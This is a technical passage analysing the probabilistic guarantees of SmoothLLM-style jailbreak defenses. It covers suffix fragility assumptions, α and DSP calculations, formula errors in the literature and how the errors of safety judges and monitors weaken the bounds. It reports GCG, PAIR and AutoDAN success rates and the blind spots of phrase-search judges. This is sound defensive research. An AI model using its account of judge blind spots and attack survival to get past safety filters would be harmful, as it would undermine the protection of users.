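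### Other prompts, attacks and models

The estimate applies to one prompt under fixed conditions. Changing q or the type of perturbation changes the prompt's α, and changing the model may too. Pratap and colleagues tested SmoothLLM with ten copies on six open models, using the same 100 semantic attack prompts for each. None of the prompts succeeded against Gemma 4, while 49 succeeded against Granite 4.1. An operator who updates the underlying model therefore has to measure α again.

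A confidence level for one prompt does not apply to a whole set of prompts. Chen and colleagues note that their 99% applies to each prompt separately, with no correction for testing 50 of them. If each bound had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one of the 50 was wrong would be 39%. An operator reading the logs has the same problem when an attacker tries many prompts, since some strong attacks will get unanimous safe votes by luck.

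Kumarappan and Mehrotra reduce the sampling error by pooling results from many prompts, but a particular prompt's α may lie well below the pooled average. They generate GCG and PAIR attacks from a set of 500 malicious requests, measure how often the damaged attacks still work, and fit a curve to the results. They report Agresti-Coull confidence intervals for the measured success rates, but they choose the settings for their 95% DSP target from the fitted curve, which leaves no allowance for error in the fit. They also caution that the curve may not hold beyond the attacks and 7-billion-parameter models they tested.

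Using more copies does not correct the judge's errors. If the judge labels a fifth of the harmful answers safe and labels every safe answer correctly, the share of jailbreak votes converges to four fifths of the true rate as N grows, and the interval narrows around that wrong value.

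## The assumption that changing characters breaks the attack

Votes give an estimate of α only after an attack has arrived. Robey and colleagues instead calculate α in advance from the defense's settings and an assumption about how easily the suffix breaks. Everything in their guarantee about attacks, rather than voting, depends on this assumption.

### What it means for a suffix to be k-unstable

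The assumption uses the Hamming distance, which is the number of positions at which two strings of equal length differ. The strings `grey cat` and `grab cat` have a Hamming distance of 2. Take a suffix S that jailbreaks the model when it follows the goal G. Robey and colleagues call S k-unstable if, for every string S′ of the same length,

JB(LLM([G; S′])) = 0 exactly when S′ differs from S in at least k positions.

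With k = 8, the assumption is that the attack always fails after eight or more changes and always works after seven or fewer. The protection depends only on the first part. The second part makes α exact instead of a lower bound, since the true α would be higher if attacks failed after fewer changes.

Read literally, the definition is too strong to hold for many attacks, because it covers every string of the same length, including other suffixes that would also have worked for that goal. Suppose an attacker finds two working suffixes of equal length that differ in 90 positions. Neither is k-unstable for any k up to 90, because 90 changes turn one into the other. This matters little for the calculation of α, since random changes will almost never produce the other suffix. The calculation requires only a claim about random changes, which is weaker than the definition's claim about all possible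 changes.

Robey and colleagues describe the assumption as a simplifying one and support it with an experiment on GCG suffixes. They altered 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the characters in each suffix and found that the ASR fell by at least half at nearly every level. At 10%, which is about nine characters of an average suffix, they report an ASR below 1%. (Their text credits this result to insertions and patches, and the caption of the plot credits it to swaps.)

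That last figure probably overstates how fragile a single suffix is. The appendix describes the same plot as the result of running SmoothLLM with 2 to 10 copies, so the figure would also reflect the effect of the vote. The two-copy results also suggest that the figure is too low. At q = 10%, GCG still succeeds 13.9% of the time on Vicuna against two swapped copies. It has to succeed on both, so its success rate on one copy must be at least 13.9%. The rate for a single damaged suffix could be below 1% only if damaging the goal, which the suffix experiment leaves intact, made the attack much stronger.

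### Calculating α for swaps

Suppose that S is k-unstable and the defense uses swaps. A copy then gets a safe label exactly when at least k characters of the suffix have changed. The number of changed characters depends on how many of the positions chosen for swapping fall in the suffix and how many of the new characters there differ from the old ones, both of which are random.

Let the prompt have m characters, of which m_S belong to the suffix. SmoothLLM picks M = ⌊qm⌋ positions (qm rounded down) from the whole prompt, each set of M positions being equally likely. The chance that exactly i of them fall in the suffix is

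Pr[X = i] = C(m_S, i) · C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M).

The first factor counts the ways to choose i positions in the suffix, the second counts the ways to choose the remaining M − i in the goal, and the denominator counts all possible choices. This is the hypergeometric distribution, which also describes drawing coloured balls from an urn without putting them back.

SmoothLLM draws each new character from an alphabet of v = 100, so it differs from the old one with probability 0.99. Given i altered positions in the suffix, the chance of at least k real changes is

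β(i) = Σ C(i, ℓ) · 0.99^ℓ · 0.01^(i−ℓ), with ℓ running from k to i.

Multiplying the two and adding up the cases gives

α = Σ Pr[X = i] · β(i), with i running from k to the smaller of M and m_S.

Robey and colleagues apply their result to 168-character prompts with 96-character suffixes, the average lengths for the 500 GCG suffixes they obtained for Llama 2. (The main text gives the suffix length as 95, which would change the α given below from 0.795 to 0.780.) The largest k they consider is 8.

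At q = 10%, the defense alters 16 positions, about nine of which fall in the suffix on average. The probability that at least eight fall there is 0.809. A new character can happen to match the one it replaces, which lowers this probability to α = 0.795. With ten copies, the DSP is 0.993.

At q = 5%, the defense selects only eight positions. All eight must land in the suffix (probability 0.00998) and all eight characters must change (probability 0.923), so α = 0.0092. The DSP is then about 0.000000016, which means the defense would stop the attack once in roughly 62 million runs. The values in between show how sharp the transition is.

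| q | Altered positions | α for k = 8 | DSP for N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 | 0.009 | 0.00000002 |
| 6% | 10 | 0.111 | 0.003 |
| 7% | 11 | 0.213 | 0.042 |
| 8% | 13 | 0.471 | 0.55 |
| 9% | 15 | 0.706 | 0.957 |
| 10% | 16 | 0.795 | 0.993 |

The DSP is just as sensitive to k. At q = 10%, a suffix that still works after nine changes instead of seven has k = 10, which lowers α to 0.41 and the DSP to 0.39. If k exceeds 16, the altered positions can never break the attack, so α is zero. The operator has to choose q without knowing k, which depends on the attacker's suffix. Robey and colleagues plot the DSP for k = 2, 5 and 8 but don't measure k for any particular suffix.

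Their own measurements also do not fit a threshold of eight. They report that q = 5% is enough to halve the ASR of GCG on both Vicuna and Llama 2, but with k = 8 the formula predicts that practically every attack gets through. Many of these suffixes must therefore break after fewer than eight changes.

### The same calculation for patches

A patch replaces M consecutive characters, starting at one of m − M + 1 equally likely positions. At q = 5% the patch is eight characters long and has 161 possible starts, 89 of which place it entirely in the suffix. Multiplying 89/161 by the 0.923 chance that all eight characters change gives α = 0.510, compared with 0.009 for swaps. At q = 10% there are 153 possible starts. The patch lies entirely in the suffix for 81 of them, and for another eight it crosses the boundary but still covers at least eight suffix characters. This gives α = 0.581, compared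 with 0.795 for swaps.

If the suffix is k-unstable with k = 8, patches are therefore much better than swaps at low q and worse at high q. A short patch usually falls entirely inside or entirely outside the suffix, while swaps nearly always make some, but not all, of their changes there. The measurements at q = 10% agree with the predicted order. With two copies, the ASR of GCG on Vicuna is 39.8% with patches and 13.9% with swaps.

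The assumption also treats eight consecutive changed characters as equivalent to eight scattered ones. This is doubtful for a model that processes text as tokens, since eight consecutive characters may span only two or three tokens, while eight scattered changes may affect eight. The calculation does not cover insertions, because they lengthen the suffix and Hamming distance is defined only for strings of equal length.

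### An error in the printed formula

The formula that Robey and colleagues print for swaps matches the one above, except that it has C(M, i) where the hypergeometric distribution has C(m_S, i). The error comes from a lemma in their appendix, which counts the ways of choosing i positions in the suffix as if there were M positions to choose from instead of m_S.

A four-character prompt whose first two characters are the goal and last two are the suffix is enough to check this. If one position is altered, the chance that it falls in the suffix is 1/2. The correct formula gives C(2, 1) · C(2, 0) / C(4, 1) = 2/4, and the printed one gives C(1, 1) · C(2, 0) / C(4, 1) = 1/4. With the printed factor, the chances of landing in the suffix and in the goal add up to 3/4 instead of 1.

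For realistic values such as q = 10% and k = 8, the printed formula gives an α of about 0.00000002 instead of 0.795. Robey and colleagues write that the formula guarantees protection even at fairly low N and q, but the printed version does not support that conclusion. They presumably computed their plots with the correct factor.

The error makes the defense look weaker than it is when M is smaller than m_S, and stronger than it is when M is larger. With a 96-character suffix in a 168-character prompt, M is smaller than m_S for every q below about 57%, and SmoothLLM normally uses 20% or less. Someone who applied the printed formula would therefore underestimate the defense and conclude that it guarantees practically nothing.

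Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), repeats the formula with the same incorrect factor. Kumarappan and Mehrotra give the correct one.

### Changes to the goal

The definition of k-unstable holds the goal G fixed and varies only the suffix, but SmoothLLM alters the whole prompt. At q = 10%, it changes about seven of the 72 characters in the average goal in each copy, along with nine in the suffix. The proof replaces the event "the copy gets a safe label" with the event "at least k characters of the suffix have changed", which is valid only if changes to the goal never affect the label.

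Damage to the request itself could raise or lower α. If the request becomes unreadable, the model may answer that it does not understand, which would add safe votes and raise α above the calculated value. But damage could also hide the word that would have triggered a refusal, or produce a confused answer that the judge mistakes for a jailbreak. A copy may then get a jailbreak vote even though its suffix has stopped working, and α would be lower than calculated.

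In theory, the problem is easy to fix by defining fragility for the whole perturbed prompt, including any changes to the goal, and then measuring it that way. Kumarappan and Mehrotra take the first of these steps.

### How attack success falls as characters change

If suffixes were k-unstable, a plot of attack success against the number of altered characters would show a cliff for each suffix. Averaged over many suffixes with different k, the curve would slope, but it would reach zero once the number of changes exceeded the largest k. Kumarappan and Mehrotra measured such curves for GCG and PAIR on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, altering the suffix with swaps or patches. The ASR fell quickly with the first few changes and then levelled off above zero. They fit each curve with

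ASR(k) = a · e^(−bk) + c,

where a + c is the success rate with no changes, b is the speed of the decay and c is the floor. Here k is simply the number of altered characters. For GCG on Llama 2 with swaps, a is 0.292, b is 0.376 and c is 0.013. The fit is close, with an R² of 0.993, and R² exceeds 0.9 for all combinations of model, attack and perturbation.

| Characters altered | Fitted ASR | Share of the ASR at zero changes |
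|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.5% | 100% |
| 2 | 15.1% | 49% |
| 4 | 7.8% | 26% |
| 6 | 4.4% | 14% |
| 8 | 2.7% | 9% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 6% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 4% |

Kumarappan and Mehrotra explain the exponential shape by supposing that an attack depends on a few critical characters. If each change hits one of them with probability p, independently of the others, the attack survives i changes with probability (1 − p)^i, which equals e^(−bi) for b = −ln(1 − p). If b is 0.376, p is about 0.31, so each change has nearly a one-in-three chance of breaking the attack. Under this model, even one change can break the attack, but no number of changes is certain to.

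Swaps produce a faster decay than patches, as the account predicts, because scattered changes are more likely to hit a critical character early. For patches on Llama 2, the fitted b is only 0.112 and the floor is 4.3%.

The floor is the most direct evidence against the k-unstable assumption, but it is also the least reliable part of the curve. A floor of 1.3% is only six or seven of the 500 prompts, and Kumarappan and Mehrotra note that it varies with how the jailbreak detector reacts to each model's outputs. Some of those prompts may therefore have produced harmless answers that the detector mislabeled, rather than attacks that survived. The gradual decline at small numbers of changes does not have this weakness because it involves far more prompts.

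The fitted curve also differs from other groups' measurements when no characters are changed. It implies that about 30% of the GCG attacks on Llama 2 succeed, while Robey and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both measured about 50%. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also say attacks on Vicuna generally start with a lower success rate than on Llama 2, whereas the other two groups found GCG far more successful on Vicuna, at 95% or more. Differences in how the groups generated or judged the attacks could explain this. Kumarappan and Mehrotra advise operators to refit the curve for their own model and threat.

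PAIR's ASR falls more slowly than GCG's and levels off at a higher value. Kumarappan and Mehrotra's explanation is that a GCG suffix depends on an exact sequence of characters, while a PAIR prompt depends on its meaning, which survives a few typing errors. Lin and colleagues found a similar contrast with q = 10% and ten copies. Swapping characters cut GCG's ASR from 95% to 3%, but PAIR's only from 98% to 72%. Substituting whole words cut PAIR's ASR further, to 50%, but GCG's only to 17%. The number of changed characters is therefore a reasonable measure of damage to a GCG suffix but a poor one for a PAIR prompt.

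### Comparing the cliff with the curve

The fitted curve can replace the k-unstable assumption in the calculation of α. The calculation then weights the curve's success rate for each possible number of altered suffix positions by the hypergeometric probability of that number. The table gives the results for 168-character prompts with 96-character suffixes. Its last row counts only suffixes that work when unaltered, by dividing the fitted success rate by its value at zero changes.

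| Assumption about the suffix | α at q = 5% | α at q = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| k-unstable, k = 2 | 0.987 | > 0.999 |
| k-unstable, k = 5 | 0.514 | 0.992 |
| k-unstable, k = 8 | 0.009 | 0.795 |
| Fitted decay, GCG on Llama 2 | 0.76 | 0.92 |

No single k reproduces the last row. At q = 5% the curve gives a higher α than k = 5 does, and at q = 10% it gives a lower one. The guarantee based on k-unstable suffixes depends on the claim that attacks with k or more changes always fail, which is optimistic. Kumarappan and Mehrotra call the guarantee "overly conservative", but that is true only of its claim that attacks with fewer than k changes always work.

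### The (k, ε) certificate

To allow for attacks that survive, Kumarappan and Mehrotra define a suffix as (k, ε)-unstable if

Pr[JB(LLM(Q)) = 1, given that at least k characters of the suffix have changed] ≤ ε.

Here Q is a randomly perturbed copy of the whole prompt. With k = 6 and ε = 0.05, copies in which six or more characters of the suffix have changed produce a jailbreak at most 5% of the time. The definition concerns random perturbations, so a second working suffix no longer refutes it. The definition also covers damage to the goal, because Q includes the goal.

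The bound on α follows in two steps. A copy has at least k altered positions in the suffix with probability Pr[X ≥ k], and such a copy is safe with probability at least 1 − ε. Copies with fewer altered positions may also be safe, but the bound gives them no credit. Therefore

α ≥ (1 − ε) · Pr[X ≥ k].

The hypergeometric probability is the same as before, with the correct factor.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra present their definition as a generalization that returns the original assumption when ε is zero, but the formula does not quite return the original α. It leaves out β(i), the chance that enough of the new characters differ from the old ones. With the 168-character prompt, q = 10% and k = 8, setting ε to zero gives 0.809 instead of 0.795. This small error makes a lower bound slightly too high.

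In their case study, the organization that wants a 95% DSP for Llama 2 against GCG first chooses ε = 0.05. It then looks for the smallest k at which the fitted ASR is at most 5%:

0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013 ≤ 0.05, which gives k ≥ 5.49.

It therefore sets k to 6. The prompt in the example has 240 characters, including a 100-character suffix, and q is 10%, so the defense alters 24 positions. On average, ten of these fall in the suffix, and the probability that at least six do is 0.978. The bound on α is 0.95 × 0.978 = 0.929.

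Kumarappan and Mehrotra suggest ten copies, but at this α two would meet the target, with a DSP of at least 1 − 0.071² = 0.995.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra give a second, tighter estimate, which uses the fitted curve to include the defense's chance of success on copies with fewer than six altered positions. This raises α to 0.9497, so a single damaged copy, with no vote, would miss the target by only 0.0003.

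### What ε should measure

The case study computes ε from the success rate over all 500 prompts, so suffixes that never worked count as fragile. The original definition of k-unstable excludes them by requiring that the unaltered prompt jailbreaks the model. An operator also cares mainly about working suffixes, since attackers can test suffixes on an undefended copy of an open model and send only the ones that succeed.

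The relevant number is the share of working suffixes that survive the changes. The fitted curve starts at 30.5% and falls to 4.4% at six changes, so about 14% of the initially successful attacks still work, assuming that suffixes which fail unaltered rarely start to work after damage. If the true initial rate is closer to the 50% that the other two groups measured, the share is about 9%. Both estimates put ε well above the chosen 0.05.

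With ε = 0.14, the bound on α falls from 0.929 to 0.84. If every working suffix has roughly this α, the DSP is at least 0.974 with two copies and 0.998 with ten, so the case study still reaches its target, though with a smaller margin. A curve averaged over prompts cannot show whether every suffix meets that condition.

The organization could instead keep ε at 0.05 and choose the k at which only 5% of the working attacks survive, which is 13 changes. But with an average of ten altered positions in the suffix, only 14% of copies have 13 or more. The bound on α drops to 0.13 and the guaranteed DSP with ten copies to about 0.005, although neither the attack nor the defense has changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also report a margin of ±0.003 on the floor c. If c is 0.016 instead of 0.013, no k is large enough to reduce the survivors to 5% of the working attacks.

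It is therefore better to set up the bound by calculating (1 − ε) · Pr[X ≥ k] for each k, using the ε that the data support at that k, and keeping the highest result. For working suffixes in this example, the best k is 6. Kumarappan and Mehrotra recommend choosing ε first, which is a poor way to set up the bound.

An operator who has the whole curve does not need a threshold. Weighting the survival rate at each number of changes by its hypergeometric probability gives an average α of about 0.925 for working suffixes. This is higher than 0.84 because most copies have more than six altered positions in the suffix, and the curve continues to fall beyond six. Unlike the bound, the average depends on the fitted curve being right at every number of changes. The threshold is useful mainly when an operator has measured attack success at only one or two levels of damage.

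The definition of fragility also includes damage to the goal, but Kumarappan and Mehrotra altered only the suffixes in their experiments. Their ε therefore describes attacks with an intact goal, while SmoothLLM in the case study would alter about 14 characters of the goal in every copy. An operator could close this gap by running the defense's actual perturbations on whole prompts and recording how often single copies succeed. This would measure α directly, so the definition would no longer be needed to calculate the DSP at that setting, though it would still help predict what happens at a different q or with a longer prompt.

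### The growth condition in Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing

Lin and colleagues replace the count of changed characters with a condition on how α depends on q. They write α as a function α(q) and assume that

α(q) ≥ α(0) + Lq

for some constant L. An attack that works on the unaltered prompt has α(0) = 0. Their Hoeffding condition gives an α that is sufficient for a DSP of 1 − ε, where ε is now the permitted chance that the vote fails. The growth condition guarantees that α is this large if

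q ≥ (1/(2L)) · (1 + √((2/N) · ln(1/ε))).

With ten copies and ε = 0.05, this comes to q ≥ 0.887/L. A larger L means the attack breaks more quickly, so less perturbation is enough.

Lin and colleagues call L the Lipschitz constant of α(q), but the guarantee needs a lower bound on how fast α grows, and a Lipschitz constant gives an upper bound. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its values at two points never differ by more than L times the distance between the points. For α, this implies α(q) ≤ α(0) + Lq when q is positive.

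For example, an attack that survives every perturbation has α(q) = 0 for all q. This constant function satisfies the Lipschitz condition for any L but violates the growth condition for every positive L. Knowing that α(q) is Lipschitz therefore does not guarantee any protection. The growth condition is a separate and stronger claim that each additional bit of perturbation makes this model refuse this attack more often, by at least a fixed amount.

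The claim also cannot hold for every q up to 100% unless L is at most 1, because α is a probability and the condition must fail once Lq exceeds 1. With L that small, the defense would have to alter at least 89% of the prompt to get a guarantee. A guarantee at q = 10% requires an L of at least 8.87, and the condition can then hold only up to a q of about 11%.

GCG on Llama 2 may satisfy such a condition. The fitted decay from the comparison of the cliff with the curve gives α = 0.92 at q = 10%. Because α rises most steeply at the start, it stays above a straight line with a slope of 9.2 up to that point, apart from rounding. This slope is just enough to meet the condition, but only for the average working suffix.

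PAIR does not appear to satisfy this assumption. If every PAIR prompt had an L of 8.87 or more, the theorem would limit the ASR to 5% at q = 10% with ten copies. Lin and colleagues measured 72% with swaps under these settings, so at least about 70% of the prompts must have failed the condition.

The growth condition also conflicts with the k-unstable assumption. For a suffix with k = 8 in a prompt of 168 characters, α is zero until q reaches 4.8%, because the defense alters fewer than eight characters below that rate. A straight line with a positive slope is above zero throughout that range, so no L satisfies the condition there. The two assumptions describe different kinds of attack, so evidence for one does not support the other.

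Lin and colleagues nevertheless combine them to argue that repairing the damaged prompts strengthens the defense. They reason that if an attack fails after k changes and the repair adds Δ changes, the disruption needs to contribute only k − Δ. They also express this as an increase in L. The argument depends on Δ being positive, but a repair can also undo changes, as when a spelling correction restores the original word. Rewriting also usually changes the prompt's length, so the number of changed positions is no longer well defined.

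Their experiments support the repair step better than this argument does. With disruption alone, the ASR of GCG was 7.2% on Vicuna and 10.3% on Qwen2.5, another open model. Adding the repair lowered it to 0% and 1.0%. These results suggest that repairing the prompt raises α for GCG, but they do not establish a minimum rate of growth for any attack, because they are ASRs after the vote, not measurements of α at several values of q.

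## The judge that casts the votes and the response that is returned

In every calculation so far, α has been the chance that a copy's response gets the label 0. Whether a response with that label is harmless depends on the judge. The judge also affects what the user receives, because SmoothLLM returns a random response from those whose labels agree with the majority vote.

### The judges in use

Robey and colleagues used different judges for different attacks, in most cases the judge from the attack's own published code. The judge for GCG searches for refusal phrases. The judge for PAIR is Llama Guard, a language model that Meta trained to classify prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. For two other attacks, GPT-4 grades the responses.

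The phrase search for open models checks for 13 phrases, including "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "I cannot". A response that contains any of them gets the label 0 (safe), and every other response gets a 1 (jailbroken). This rule mislabels some responses. A refusal worded "I can't help with that" contains none of the phrases, so it counts as a jailbreak. A set of harmful instructions that includes the words "As an example" counts as safe, because "As an" is on the list. The list for closed models is longer and includes "legally", "creativity" and "awesome coffee".

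Ji and colleagues use GPT-3.5 as the judge instead, since no list can cover every possible refusal. They still define the label by whether the response declines to answer, so in principle their judge detects refusals, not harm. Lin and colleagues allow either a phrase search or a language model that gives each response a score, which they convert to 0 or 1 with a threshold. With a higher threshold, the judge flags fewer harmless responses but misses more harmful ones.

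### Where the proof depends on the judge

The DSP is the probability that the judge labels the returned response 0. That label always equals the vote V, so the first step of the proof can replace the label with V, and the remaining steps only require counting votes.

This step works because the same judge casts the votes and decides whether the defense succeeded. In the code that Robey and colleagues released, one phrase-search function labels the responses to the copies and then labels the returned response to calculate the ASR.

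The theorem therefore gives the probability that the judge would label the returned response safe, which may differ from the probability that the response is harmless. In the extreme case of a judge that labels every response 0, α is 1 and the binomial formula gives a DSP of 1 for every prompt, even though the defense returns the response to a randomly chosen perturbed copy. The binomial formula alone allows this judge, but the k-unstable assumption excludes it by requiring a label of 1 for the response to the unaltered attack. If a person or a better judge scores the returned response, the label may differ from V, and the formula no longer describes the result.

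### How labeling errors change the result

Three numbers describe the responses to one attack prompt and the judge's errors on them:

- h is the chance that a copy's response is truly harmful.
- u is the judge's miss rate, the share of harmful responses that it labels 0.
- w is its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless responses that it labels 1.

A response can get the label 0 either because it is harmful and the judge missed it, with probability hu, or because it is harmless and the judge got it right, with probability (1 − h)(1 − w). The α in the formula is the sum of the two:

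α = hu + (1 − h)(1 − w).

When the vote is "safe", the defense returns a random response with the label 0. The chance that this response is harmful is

hu / (hu + (1 − h)(1 − w)).

Suppose a perturbed copy produces a harmful response with probability h = 0.3, and the judge labels a harmful response safe with probability u = 0.2 and a harmless one unsafe with probability w = 0.05. The judge then labels a copy's response safe with probability α = 0.06 + 0.665 = 0.725. If the majority vote is safe, the returned response is harmful with probability 0.06/0.725, or about 8%. Increasing the number of copies, N, makes a safe vote more likely but does not change this 8%.

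The table shows the effect of adding copies. Its last column also includes runs in which the vote is "jailbreak" and the defense returns a response labeled 1. Such responses are harmful 87% of the time.

| N | Chance of failure under the formula | Actual chance of a harmful response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 30% |
| 2 | 8% | 14% |
| 10 | 3.1% | 11% |
| 20 | 0.9% | 9% |
| No limit | 0% | 8% |

With twenty perturbed copies of the prompt, the formula understates the chance of a harmful answer by a factor of about ten. An attacker can also resubmit the prompt, and at a 9% chance per run, eight runs are more likely than not to produce at least one harmful answer.

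The chance of a harmful response after a safe vote depends mainly on h. With the same judge, it falls to 0.2% if the perturbation almost always breaks the attack and h is only 0.01. If the attack usually survives and h is 0.9, it is 65%. The judge's misses therefore matter little against GCG at a well-chosen q, but a lot against fluent attacks that survive typing errors.

### Confused replies counted as jailbreaks

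False alarms instead make the defense look worse than it is. Robey and colleagues found that with four copies or fewer, altering 20% of the prompt sometimes gave a higher ASR than altering less of it. The model often replied to these garbled prompts that the question made no sense. These replies are harmless, but they contain none of the refusal phrases, so the GCG judge labels them 1.

In one example from Robey and colleagues, Llama 2 thanks the user for the "guidelines", promises to follow ethical standards, and then explains that the question consists of unrelated words and symbols. The phrase search counts this as a successful attack. Robey and colleagues call the level of damage at which this begins the incoherency threshold, and they advise choosing a q small enough for the prompt to keep its meaning.

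In the derivation, raising q lowers h but can raise w, so α may fall even as the responses become safer. This also makes it harder to choose q from measured ASRs. An operator who uses a phrase search may choose a lower q than is best, or conclude that an attack survives when the perturbation has only made the prompt unintelligible to the model.

### Errors that all copies share

The derivation assumes that the judge's misses are independent, so a judge with a 20% miss rate would miss 20% of the harmful responses to any given attack. But a judge could have the same miss rate if it caught every harmful response to 80% of attacks and none of the harmful responses to the other 20%. This could happen if, for example, it cannot process the language of the responses or does not classify a certain subject as dangerous.

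For an attack in such a blind spot, u is 1. If the attack also survives perturbation well, with h = 0.9, and w stays at 0.05, then α is 0.9 + 0.095 = 0.995. With ten copies, the formula gives a DSP of practically 1, even though the returned response is harmful 90% of the time.

With accidental misses at u = 0.2, about 73% of the votes on the same attack would be "jailbreak", and an operator reading the logs would notice a problem. With a blind spot, the votes are nearly always unanimously "safe". A confidence bound on α would then be high and correct, because α describes only the judge's labels. The operator cannot find the error by adding more copies, and needs a different judge or a person to read some of the responses.

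### The theorem on an imperfect oracle

In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis and colleagues study models that take an image and a prompt. They prove that a vote can remain informative even if the judge, which they call an oracle, makes mistakes.

Let p be the true probability of one of two answers, such as "harmless", and let s be the probability that the oracle reports that answer. Suppose that the oracle is wrong with probability ε, whichever answer is the true one. It reports "harmless" if the response is harmless and it is right, or if the response is harmful and it is wrong:

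s = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε.

Solving for p gives

p = (s − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

If ε is below one half, p rises with s, so a lower confidence bound on s gives a lower bound on p. For example, if the bound on s is 0.8 and the oracle is wrong 10% of the time, p is at least 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. A second theorem shows that if ε is unknown but below one half, a lower confidence bound on s that is above one half is also valid for p, with no correction. Errors that are equally common in both directions pull the observed share s towards one half, so when s is above one half, p is at least as large.

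The result depends on that symmetry. Seferis and colleagues assume a single ε for both kinds of error, but a safety judge may miss harmful responses much more often than it flags harmless ones. Suppose 30% of responses are harmful (h = 0.3), and the judge misses 20% of the harmful ones (u = 0.2) and flags 5% of the harmless ones (w = 0.05). It then reports 72.5% of the responses as safe, when only 70% are. The observed share is not a valid lower bound on the true share, even though the judge is wrong on only 9.5% of the responses. This happens whenever misses outnumber false alarms, which is when hu > (1 − h)w.

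Unequal errors can even reverse the majority. If h = 0.6, u = 0.25 and w = 0.05, the judge labels 53% of the responses safe, although only 40% are safe. Its overall error rate is 17%, far below one half.

The calculation can be repaired by using separate error rates. The true share of harmless responses is

1 − h = (s − u) / (1 − u − w),

which becomes the formula of Seferis and colleagues when u and w are equal. An operator who only knows an upper limit on u can insert that limit and set w to 0, which gives the lowest possible value. With s = 0.725 and u no more than 0.2, at least 65.6% of the responses are harmless. Under this more cautious rule, the judge would have to label more than 60% of the responses safe, instead of 50%, to show that most of them are. The limit on u has to hold for the particular attack, however, so the repair does not help with a blind spot.

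The theorem has two other limitations here. It applies to noise added to the image while the text of the prompt stays fixed. It also certifies the majority label but not the text the user receives, so even when most responses are harmless, the returned response may be one the oracle mislabeled.

### How accurate safety judges are

Measurements of output filters give some idea of realistic values for u and w. Ji and colleagues tested LLMFilter, in which a model checks its own responses for harmful content, on 50 harmful requests per attack. GCG and PAIR both succeeded every time on an undefended Vicuna, so the share of attacks that still succeeded with the filter in place directly estimates its miss rate. That rate was 4% for GCG and 30% for PAIR. The model was therefore much worse at recognizing its own harmful answers when PAIR's fluent prompts had produced them.

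The filter also did worse on harmless prompts. Vicuna's accuracy on InstructionFollow, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 46.8% to 28.7%. If the filter was equally likely to block right and wrong answers, it blocked about 39% of all answers. The same calculation gives 8% for GPT-3.5, where the filter missed roughly 24% of PAIR attacks. Ji and colleagues also attribute the loss of accuracy to false positives.

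These figures come from 2024, and the models date from 2022 and 2023, so newer models may well be better judges. The scores also rely on GPT-3.5 as the final judge, which makes errors too. Still, the 20% miss rate in the example above is not pessimistic for judges of that generation. If the miss rate were u = 0.3, the chance of a harmful response after a safe vote would be 12% rather than 8%.

*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* describes how CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, tested commercial monitoring systems. No system detected more than 80% of the harmful cases in every category. Most of the specialized ones often failed to flag a harmful question asked directly, but flagged any question placed in a known jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe. They seem to have learned what attacks look like instead of what makes a request harmful.

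CeSIA's examples concern users' questions, whereas the judge in a voting defense evaluates answers, so the rates may not carry over. The kind of error is still relevant, because a monitor that reacts to the form of a text will tend to make the same mistake on every copy of a prompt, which is closer to a systematic error than a random one.

### Filtering the output instead of voting

If a judge can recognize harmful responses accurately, there seems to be little reason to vote. The system could answer the original prompt once, have the judge label the answer, and refuse if the label is 1. This takes one model call instead of N, and an honest user gets an answer to the prompt they wrote rather than to a perturbed copy.

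We can use the derivation to compare the two approaches. We assume that an attack always works on the intact prompt and that h, u and w are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.05, as before. To make the comparison fair, we assume that a majority vote for "jailbreak" also leads to a refusal.

| Method | Model calls | Attacker gets a harmful response | Honest user gets refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter the answer to the intact prompt | 1 | 20% | 5% |
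| Filter the answer to one damaged copy | 1 | 6% | 5% |
| Ten copies, refuse if most labels are 1 | 10 | 8% | 0.0003% |
| Ten copies, refuse if any label is 1 | 10 | 0.3% | 40% |

Damaging the prompt accounts for most of the improvement over a plain filter. The majority vote does slightly worse against the attack than a filter on a single damaged copy, because it tolerates up to five jailbreak labels before refusing, but it almost eliminates false alarms. Refusing after any jailbreak label stops far more attacks, but few operators would accept the resulting false alarms. With a judge of harm, the case for a majority vote is therefore that it rarely refuses honest users, although it requires ten times as many calls and gives those users an answer to a damaged question.

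The case for voting is stronger when the judge recognizes only refusals. A phrase search cannot tell which subjects are dangerous, and it would be useless as a filter on the response to the intact prompt, since a successful jailbreak usually produces no refusal. But once perturbation has broken the attack, the model's safety training takes effect again and the model refuses most copies of the request, so the vote can detect the harmful request from those refusals. Recognizing a refusal is also easier than recognizing harm, takes less computation, and requires no second model.

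This works only if the model would refuse the request without the attack and the damage breaks the attack. If the model complies with most of the damaged copies, the judge correctly classifies those responses as compliant, and the defense returns a harmful answer. A filter applied to the answer might still block it.

In a direct comparison by Ji and colleagues, the filter did better against PAIR. The table gives ASRs for PAIR prompts written against the undefended model and for PAIR attacks run directly against the defended model, as well as accuracy on InstructionFollow. SmoothLLM uses swaps here.

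| Model | Defense | PAIR | PAIR against the defended model | Instruction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | None | 100% | 76% | 46.8% |
| Vicuna | LLMFilter | 30% | 44% | 28.7% |
| Vicuna | SmoothLLM | 46% | 48% | 18.7% |
| Llama 2 | None | 86% | 16% | 44.7% |
| Llama 2 | LLMFilter | 14% | 4% | 23.5% |
| Llama 2 | SmoothLLM | 36% | 4% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | None | 92% | 52% | 60.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | LLMFilter | 22% | 28% | 55.8% |
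| GPT-3.5 | SmoothLLM | 60% | 36% | 38.3% |

The filter preserves more accuracy on all three models and stops more of the ready-made PAIR prompts. Its advantage shrinks when the attack targets the defended model, where the gap between 44% and 48% is only two of the 50 requests tested. SmoothLLM does better against GCG on Vicuna, with an ASR of 0% compared with the filter's 4%. It also does better when AutoDAN, another attack in fluent language, targets the defended Vicuna, with an ASR of 56% compared with 70%.

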